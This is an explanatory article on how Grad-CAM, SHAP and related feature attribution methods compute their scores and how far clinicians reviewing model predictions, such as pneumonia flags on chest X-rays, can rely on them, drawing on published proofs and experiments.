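# How reliable Grad-CAM and SHAP are for people who review AI predictions

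## What a feature attribution tells a human reviewer

A feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a score, meant to measure how much that part contributed to one particular prediction. For an image, software usually overlays the scores in colour as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Grad-CAM makes coarse heatmaps for image models, while SHAP is a family of methods that score each input variable. Both work on models that are already trained, and one intended use is to help the reviewer, the person who checks a prediction before anyone acts on it.

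Suppose an emergency doctor opens the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough and a fever. A model estimates a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, and a heatmap marks the lower part of the right lung in red. The doctor can start antibiotics, order a CT scan or look for another cause, such as fluid from heart failure. The red patch is where a radiologist might well expect to find pneumonia, and the doctor has to decide how much weight to give that.

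*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a model of this sort, which takes an X-ray and produces a probability of pneumonia and a heatmap. The task is hard for people too, because pneumonia often looks vague on an X-ray and can resemble harmless abnormalities. The model scored 0.435 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. Software can also mark disease that an expert does not find. In one case from *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a program marked consolidation, a dense area that is a common sign of pneumonia, in the left lung of a 45-year-old man. The other readers had not seen it, and the senior radiologist did not confirm it.

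Some coloured overlays are not attributions, because they show the probability that something is wrong at each spot rather than how much that spot contributed to a score. One example is the heatmap from CXR-AID, a commercial program that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since April 2023. Its colours run from blue for low probability to red for high, according to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026). The program checks for three kinds of abnormality, but its heatmap does not show which kind it has found. Among 340 sides of the chest with no pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), it raised 19 false alarms, ten of them over folds of skin.

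### From pixels to a class score

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in features and estimates a target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die. Age and existing illnesses are features, and death is the target. When the input is an X-ray, every pixel is a feature.

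During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples with known answers, called labels, and gradually adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. CheXNet's training examples came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Nothing in this procedure limits a model to medically sensible evidence. It may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task, such as a hospital's marker on the film. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

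Most heatmap research concerns convolutional networks. These pass small filters over an image, layer after layer, and each filter detects where a particular pattern occurs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet on images of 320 by 320 pixels. Its convolutional layers reduce each image to a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 numbers in each cell. The network averages each of those numbers over the grid, then calculates a class score for each of 14 findings as a weighted sum of the averages. A fixed formula converts the score to a probability, and the software flags the finding if the probability passes a threshold. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a heatmap made from this grid cannot show fine detail.

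The gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if one number, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed by a tiny amount while everything else stayed fixed. Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from gradients at the last convolutional layer. SHAP instead compares the model's output when a feature is present with its output when the feature is absent.

### The question behind the scores

An attribution divides up a difference. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's score on the input under review and *f*(*x*′) for its score on a baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) that serves as the point of comparison. Many methods, SHAP among them, aim at scores φ that satisfy

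*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where *d* is the number of features. Grad-CAM's values do not in general add up in this way, though they too concern the score of one chosen class.

A feature's attribution depends on the baseline, meaning the case or group the prediction is compared with. Say a model puts a 70-year-old patient's risk of death at 30 per cent and the average patient's at 10. Age may account for a good part of the 20-point gap between them, but it accounts for none of the difference between this patient and others aged exactly 70. Both results can be correct, and a reviewer who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison is on the screen. Even with a fixed baseline, as Wang and colleagues observe, there are *d* unknown scores and only one prediction, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the prediction among the features. Each method adds its own rules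 to pick one.

A feature attribution does not show whether the prediction is right. In the network just described, before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the heatmap summed over all its cells is exactly a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map lays out across the image the evidence that the score already summarises. A doctor who takes the glow over the lung as a second opinion is therefore counting the same evidence twice. A confident false alarm also comes from strong apparent evidence for pneumonia, and in their data that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for correct flags.

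A high score does not mean that a feature is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues describe an illness that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, an accurate model corrects each reading for the patient's age. Age then receives a score even though it carries no information about the illness by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues list SHAP among the methods that assign importance to such variables. The attribution is accurate in that the model does use age, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that age raises the risk of this illness. A doctor who rejected the model for using an irrelevant variable might be rejecting a good model.

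People also read attributions as forecasts of what would happen if a feature changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, found this reading in published applied papers and rejected it. One of their formulas, which they use to make a different point, shows why the reading fails. Suppose a model with a single feature computes 1 − e^(−5*x*). At *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0, the feature is credited with the whole difference in output, about 0.993. Yet raising *x* from 1 to 2 would increase the output by less than 0.007, because the curve has flattened. Even a correct forecast of the model's output may not apply to the patient, since treating a symptom may lower a model's score without changing the underlying condition.

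### Faithful, plausible, stable and useful

People who call an explanation "good" may have any of four properties in mind, and an attribution can have one without the others.

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. For the wolf-and-husky model, a heatmap concentrated on the snow is faithful. If that model is given a photo of a husky in snow, it may well predict "wolf", and the heatmap will be just as faithful even though the prediction is wrong. Attributions are most useful in cases like this, because anyone can see that snow is no reason to call a dog a wolf.

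*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. For example, the pneumonia model might depend on a marker in the corner of the film because the hospital that uses the marker treats sicker patients. If the heatmap highlights the lung instead, the doctor sees a sensible picture and has no cue to look further. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

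Developers of medical models often report plausibility as evidence that a model is trustworthy. *HybridCATNet*, which describes a pneumonia model, reports that clinicians rated the model's Grad-CAM maps 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians rated another chest model's maps 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but they reviewed only images that the model had classified correctly. Neither rating shows whether the maps are faithful to the model, and the second excludes misclassified images, for which a reviewer would most need a warning.

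A stable attribution stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a technician brightens an X-ray slightly and the predicted probability of pneumonia stays at 0.8, the highlighted area should not move to the other lung. Stability is easy to achieve on its own. A program that coloured the middle of every image red would be stable but would reveal nothing about the model. Instability, however, may not prove that an attribution is unfaithful. It does if one accepts what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But in many networks the gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images while the score hardly changes. A method that reports the gradient correctly will then look unstable, partly because of the model itself.

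How useful a feature attribution is depends on the reviewer's task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. If a program draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction rarely allows such a check. A heatmap over the lung falls between the two. It directs the doctor to a place, which helps if the doctor had overlooked it, but the doctor still has to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the shadow there is pneumonia.

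An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

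### Which evidence bears on which property

The four properties don't always occur together, so a result about one cannot substitute for results about the others. Research on Grad-CAM and SHAP falls into six broad kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Property it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Faithfulness and stability, in principle | Hold only under stated assumptions about the model and the method |
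| Tests with randomised models or planted cues | Faithfulness | Passing shows that a method avoids one known failure |
| Comparisons between runs, models and methods | Stability | Consistent scores may be consistently wrong |
| Comparisons with experts' markings and with model errors | Plausibility, and usefulness as a warning signal | Agreement with an expert does not show what the model used |
| Experiments with reviewers | Usefulness | Results depend on the task, the readers and the model's accuracy |
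| Reports from practice | Usefulness under working conditions | Many things change at once |

Faithfulness is the hardest to test. Experts cannot judge it by inspection because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore run removal tests on the model. They delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the class score falls (comprehensiveness), or they keep only those features and check whether the class score stays high (sufficiency). The two measures can conflict. Suppose a model flags pneumonia whenever it detects either of two signs, and an image contains both. An explanation that includes only one sign scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that sign alone keeps the class score high, but it fails on comprehensiveness, because the other sign keeps the score high after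 the first is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures and a third, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, testers have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose the explanation is meant to serve.

Removing part of an X-ray also creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the model's score may fall because important evidence is gone or only because the image is unusual. Tests with planted cues avoid part of this problem. The researcher adds a known shortcut to the training data, confirms that the trained model depends on it, then checks whether the attribution highlights it.

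## How Grad-CAM and SHAP compute their scores

Grad-CAM uses the numbers in one layer of a neural network, together with their gradients. It can lose information when it averages those gradients. SHAP in its general form only requires running the model on altered inputs, so it works with any kind of model, including neural networks and sets of decision trees. Its results depend on how the software fills in a feature that it treats as absent.

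### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method to work on convolutional networks without changes to their structure. It usually starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs in each part of the image. The chest X-ray network of Chapagai and colleagues has 1,024 such maps, each of 10 by 10 cells. The software then works as follows:

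1. It runs the image through the network and takes the score for one class, such as pneumonia, before the network converts that score to a probability.
2. It computes the gradient of the score at every cell of every feature map.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the weighted maps together, cell by cell.
5. It sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

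For a class score *y* and feature maps *A*ₖ with *Z* cells each, the weights and the heatmap are

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals to show only the evidence for the chosen class. When they kept these totals, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. Dropping them also means that a doctor looking at a pneumonia heatmap sees none of the evidence against pneumonia, even if it nearly outweighed the evidence in favour.

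Grad-CAM can draw a heatmap for any class the user chooses. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "tiger cat" map covers only the cat and the "boxer" map covers only the dog. Software can also draw a pneumonia heatmap for an X-ray when the model gives pneumonia a 3 per cent chance. That map may look just as red as one for a confident prediction, because programs commonly rescale each heatmap so that its brightest cell equals 1. After rescaling, the colours show where the evidence is strongest within one image, and a reviewer cannot use them to compare two patients.

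The heatmap is coarse because it starts with only one value for each cell in the last convolutional layer's grid. In VGG and AlexNet, two well-known image networks, that grid is 14 by 14, which gives 196 values. Step 5 enlarges the heatmap by interpolating between these values, which produces smooth outlines but adds no information. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their filters respond to simpler patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer as the best compromise between capturing meaning and preserving position, and found that maps from earlier layers were much less specific to the chosen class. They also built a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by a second map that scores individual pixels. That second map is nearly the same for every class, so the information about the class still comes from the coarse grid.

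### What the averaging loses

Averaging the gradients in step 3 can put the brightest colour in the wrong place. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two cells, whose values are [1, 2]. A linear layer then computes the class score by multiplying the first cell by 3 and the second by −1 and adding the products. The gradients are these multipliers, [3, −1], and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by this average and gives [1, 2], so the second cell is the brightest even though it lowered the class score.

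Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a small change that avoids this. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before it adds the maps together:

HiResCAM = Σₖ (∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ) ⊙ *A*ₖ

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives [3, −2]. The two numbers add up to the score, and once the software drops the negative one, only the cell that supported the class stays lit.

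Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the user applies HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer. The fully connected layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of all its inputs, so HiResCAM's cell-by-cell products are the terms that the network adds up to get the score, apart from a constant.

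Many common networks average each feature map over the whole grid before that final layer. All the cells of a map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and the two methods give identical heatmaps. Standard versions of ResNet and DenseNet work this way, and CheXNet is a DenseNet, so the error in the two-cell example cannot occur in CheXNet if the user applies Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. In a network such as VGG, which ends in several fully connected layers, this error is possible, and neither method is guaranteed to give an accurate heatmap.

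Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells of the grid rather than pixels. Each layer of filters combines information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers the number in one cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the square the heatmap colours. A bright cell over the right lung shows that the number stored there raised the score, but some of the pixels that produced that number may lie outside the square.

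To compare the methods in practice, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging stage from a ResNet and a DenseNet and trained both on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM departed from the true terms of the score in all 20 object classes, while HiResCAM's error was zero because it computes those terms. They then showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to crowd workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM version to be bigger, smoother and better focused on the named object, so the less faithful heatmap often looked more plausible. In examples from chest CT scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, so a radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might have rejected a model for a fault it did not have.

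### Shapley values

SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations. It takes its formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide the gains of a group fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the model's output as the gain. Write *v*(*S*) for the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set *S*. The score of feature *i* is

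φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *d* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature *i* joins the features already known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. One can therefore get the same number by revealing the features one at a time in random order, noting how much the expected output changes when feature *i* appears, and averaging over all orders.

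For example, a model might multiply two inputs, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both inputs are 1 a quarter of the time, and the output is 0 otherwise, so the average output is 0.25. In the case (1, 1), the output is 1. Learning that *x*₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and then learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises it to 1. In this order *x*₁ contributes 0.25 and *x*₂ contributes 0.5. In the other order the amounts are swapped. Each feature's average contribution over the two orders is 0.375, and together they add up to 0.75, the difference between this output and the average one.

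The order matters because the two inputs act jointly. In a linear model with independent features, the order doesn't matter, and a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. If such a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each year of age, and the average patient is 50, a 70-year-old's SHAP value for age is 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the average output add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. For a given *v*, only Shapley values have all three properties.

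Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate consistency with two small decision trees. The first puts a patient's risk at 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. The second is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so the cough matters more. The older Saabas method considers features only in the order the tree checks them. It is inconsistent because, for a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second. SHAP gives the cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second. In the first tree, this patient's risk is 60 points above average. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide those points between the two symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. This suggests that people find SHAP's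 rule natural, at least for a case this simple.

The three properties leave the definition of *v* open. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers have defined *v* in many ways and got very different scores for the same prediction. The paper argues that this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless. The definitions differ mostly in how they treat an absent feature.

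### Two ways to treat an absent feature

Few models can run with an input missing, so the software has to supply a value for each feature outside *S*. Interventional SHAP takes these values from the baseline set without regard to the features it already knows. Conditional SHAP takes them only from cases that match the known features. If the known feature is that a patient is 80 years old and blood pressure is absent, interventional SHAP tries the blood pressures of everyone in the baseline set, including the 20-year-olds. Conditional SHAP tries blood pressures that are typical at 80. The two definitions are

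interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

where E means the average, *x*_S the patient's values for the known features, and *X*_rest the values drawn for the others. Some papers call the first version marginal and the second observational. They agree when the features are independent of each other, which medical measurements seldom are.

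Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that returns its first input, *f* = *x*₁. The second input, *x*₂, always equals the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the SHAP scores of the two inputs must add up to 0.5.

| What is known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
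|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. Conditional SHAP accounts for the fact that *x*₁ = 1 whenever *x*₂ = 1, so it gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses *x*₂. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂.

Conditional SHAP also gives credit to unused features when the data is real. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a national health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit, although the model had no access to it, while interventional SHAP gave it none. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes model on ten variables,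 seven of which had no influence on the output, and conditional SHAP gave those seven nonzero scores as well.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one. They reason that an explanation of a prediction describes a program, whose inputs cause its output. To learn what one input does, one sets its value and lets the others vary as they usually do, regardless of any correlations among patients. The main objection is that this creates impossible cases. For example, interventional SHAP may combine one patient's upper blood pressure reading with another's lower reading, so that the lower exceeds the upper. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still enters the score.

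The copied-input example also provides an argument for conditional SHAP. On data where *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, a model that returns *x*₁, one that returns *x*₂ and one that returns their mean make identical predictions. Chance may determine which of them a training run produces. Interventional SHAP scores the inputs differently for each model, while conditional SHAP gives each input 0.25 in all three. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about an illness may prefer conditional SHAP because its scores do not depend on which of these models training produced.

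Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they ran one experiment to support each. In the first, imaginary loan applicants changed their features to average values, starting with the features that SHAP had ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk of default much faster. That result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score is the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its average. The second experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40, partly because the type of model used tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. With a model that spreads its coefficients over the whole group, interventional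 SHAP also divided the credit among the correlated genes.

For someone reviewing a model's predictions, the interventional version better matches faithfulness as defined earlier, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most explanations of a model. The conditional version can help in audits by revealing that a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers left out, such as ethnicity. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a high score for such a characteristic may mislead auditors into believing that the model uses it directly.

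It is often unclear which version a published result contains. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but, to simplify the calculation, estimated it as if the features were independent, which gives the interventional scores. Software for the conditional version, such as the package described in *shapr* (2025), has to estimate how all the features vary together. Looking up matching patients in the training data works poorly because few people share exactly the same age, weight and blood results. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a patient's values is unique in the data, this approach gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

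### Making the sum tractable

The Shapley formula requires *v* for every possible set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, while 30 have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by sampling some of the sets. For each sampled set, it fills in the absent features from the baseline data, runs the model and records the average output. It then fits a linear equation to the results, with one coefficient per feature, and these coefficients are the estimated SHAP scores.

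The method depends on how much weight the fit gives to each set. For a set of size *s*, the weight is

(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *s*) × *s* × (*d* − *s*)]

where C(*d*, *s*) is the number of different sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which in practice means that the software forces the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every set included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For small problems one can do exactly that. An R package described in R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* calculates exact values, for the chosen baseline data, with up to eight features.

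With more features, the scores are estimates that depend on the software's settings. The documentation of the SHAP library for Python gives a default of 2,048 model evaluations plus two for each feature, or 2,108 for 30 features. Since version 0.47, the default also selects only the top ten features. With 30 features, a score of zero may therefore mean that the software left the feature out of the final fit, so it doesn't prove that the feature had no effect.

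TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for decision trees, gets exact results without trying every set of features. A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits, such as whether the patient is over 65, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A program can find the expected output for one set of known features by walking down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this walk for every set would be far too slow, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all sets that would reach each leaf. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley weights depend on set size.

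The time to compute the scores for a tree then grows with the number of leaves multiplied by the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with each feature. Most tree-based models used in practice add up the outputs of many trees, so each feature's SHAP score is the sum of its scores from the individual trees. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. With a later algorithm, *Linear TreeShap* (2022), the time grows with the number of leaves multiplied by the depth instead of its square.

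The original TreeSHAP handles absent features in a third way, by averaging over a tree's branches in proportion to the training samples that went down each one. A feature on which no tree splits gets a score of zero, as in interventional SHAP, but the other features' scores can differ from the interventional ones. The SHAP library's current documentation calls this method path-dependent. By default, the library uses the interventional method if the user supplies baseline data and the path-dependent method if not. Two hospitals using this default could get different scores for the same model and patient because only one of them supplied baseline data.

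For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes scores for small components of the network and combines them layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It is faster than KernelSHAP, but its scores are only approximate.

### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients is another method that divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the distance each feature has travelled:

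IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

For the earlier example, 1 − e^(−5*x*), the gradient at *x* = 1 is about 0.03, but Integrated Gradients also counts the steep part of the curve near zero and returns the full 0.993. The method needs a model with gradients, so it does not work on decision trees. It also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. If the baseline is a black image, the black parts of an X-ray score zero, including any air trapped around a lung. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on attributions that add up in this way, which apply to both Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

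LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It makes many copies of the image, replaces some patches in each with an average of the surrounding pixels, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear equation that predicts the model's output from which patches are intact, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The equation's coefficients are the patches' scores. KernelSHAP uses the same procedure with different weights. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the prediction and can violate consistency.

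### What a report must state

A heatmap or a bar chart of SHAP scores is incomplete without the settings used to produce it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and they consider the definition of *v* often the most important choice for Shapley methods. The table shows how the settings could be sufficiently described for two imaginary models, a chest X-ray network and a set of decision trees that predicts death.

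| Choice | Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray | SHAP on a mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last convolutional layer, 10 by 10 cells | Does not apply |
| Baseline | None | 500 random adult patients from the training data |
| Absent features | Does not apply | Interventional |
| Feature unit | One cell, drawn as 32 by 32 pixels | One clinical variable, with both blood pressure readings as a single unit |
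| Output explained | Pneumonia score before conversion to a probability | Log-odds of death within five years |
| Processing | Negatives dropped, brightest cell set to 1 | TreeSHAP, all features shown |

SHAP scores depend on what the analyst treats as a single feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three signs are all present and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is a patient with none of them. For a patient with all three, each sign gets a SHAP score of one third. If the analyst treats the second and third signs as one feature, the first sign's score rises to one half for the same model and patient. The same applies to images, where a feature may be a pixel, a square or an irregular patch.

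SHAP explains different outputs for different tree models, which often causes confusion. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for tree models, the SHAP library by default explains the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. For random forests from the scikit-learn library, it explains the probability itself. The change in risk that a log-odds score represents depends on the starting risk. A score of 1 raises a risk of 10 per cent to 23 per cent, and a risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. A doctor who reads both kinds of score in the same way will misjudge how much a feature mattered, even when every score is correct.

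## What has been proved about attribution scores

Even when a study states every setting, people tend to conclude more from a SHAP score than it supports. Researchers have proved that a score may give no information about how the model would react to a small change in the input. They have also proved that no ranking of features can match every equally good model when two features are interchangeable, and that the largest Shapley value can go to a feature that makes no difference to the prediction. These proofs show that such problems can occur under stated assumptions, but not how often they occur with models in use.

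### Scores and small changes to the input

Reviewers often ask what a model would do if one feature were a little different, such as whether the predicted risk would fall if the patient's blood pressure were lower, or whether the pneumonia score would change without the marker in the corner of the film. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some attributions are not enough to answer such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function and baseline values.

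A complete attribution method can give a score of 0 to a feature that influences the output. Consider a model with one feature, *f*(*x*) = 10*x*(1 − *x*), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is 0 at both points, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 0. Raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 still changes the output by −1.1, so a user might wrongly conclude from the score that the feature has no influence. The score correctly compares the outputs at 0 and 1, but it doesn't show that the output rises to 2.5 and falls back to 0 between them.

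The score can also change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. Suppose a flat line at 2.5 replaces the part of the curve below *x* = 0.5. The new model is identical to the old one around *x* = 1, but its output at the baseline is now 2.5, so the score becomes −2.5. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same method in their general proof to construct, for any behaviour near the input and any number, a model with that behaviour and that number as its score.

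The construction needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that neighbourhood is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that follow any chosen pattern near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition if they use ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

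Bilodeau and colleagues state their result as a limit on a hypothesis test. The user has two candidate descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the description. A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. For complete and linear methods, the theorem gives

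specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than the coin. A rising model and a falling model can have the same score, and no rule based on the score can tell them apart.

This is the worst case over all the models in the class, and a user might do better on average, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a simple family of models, *axⁿ* − *x*, in which *a* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With *n* = 2, an input of 1 and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the output rises with *x* at that input if *a* is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if *a* is above 4. A user who relies on the score's sign to tell whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output will be wrong for about 31 per cent of these models.

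Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further evidence, but not that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any particular rule.

The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM's values do not always add up to the prediction. This is not evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable, since nobody has proved that its heatmaps can be used to answer such questions either, and the guarantee for HiResCAM covers only the image the network was given.

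### Eight datasets and a direct test

Trained networks might behave better than the models in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, five of them tables and three of them collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. This showed whether raising the feature actually produced a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

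SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On the image data, no method clearly beat guessing.

Both questions concern small changes, which favours methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input over SHAP. The image tests also treated single pixels as features and sampled ten of them at a time. A radiologist looks at patches, and a single pixel of a small photograph may have too little effect for any method to detect. The results for tables are therefore better evidence about SHAP, and the image results provide little evidence about whether a heatmap marks the right region.

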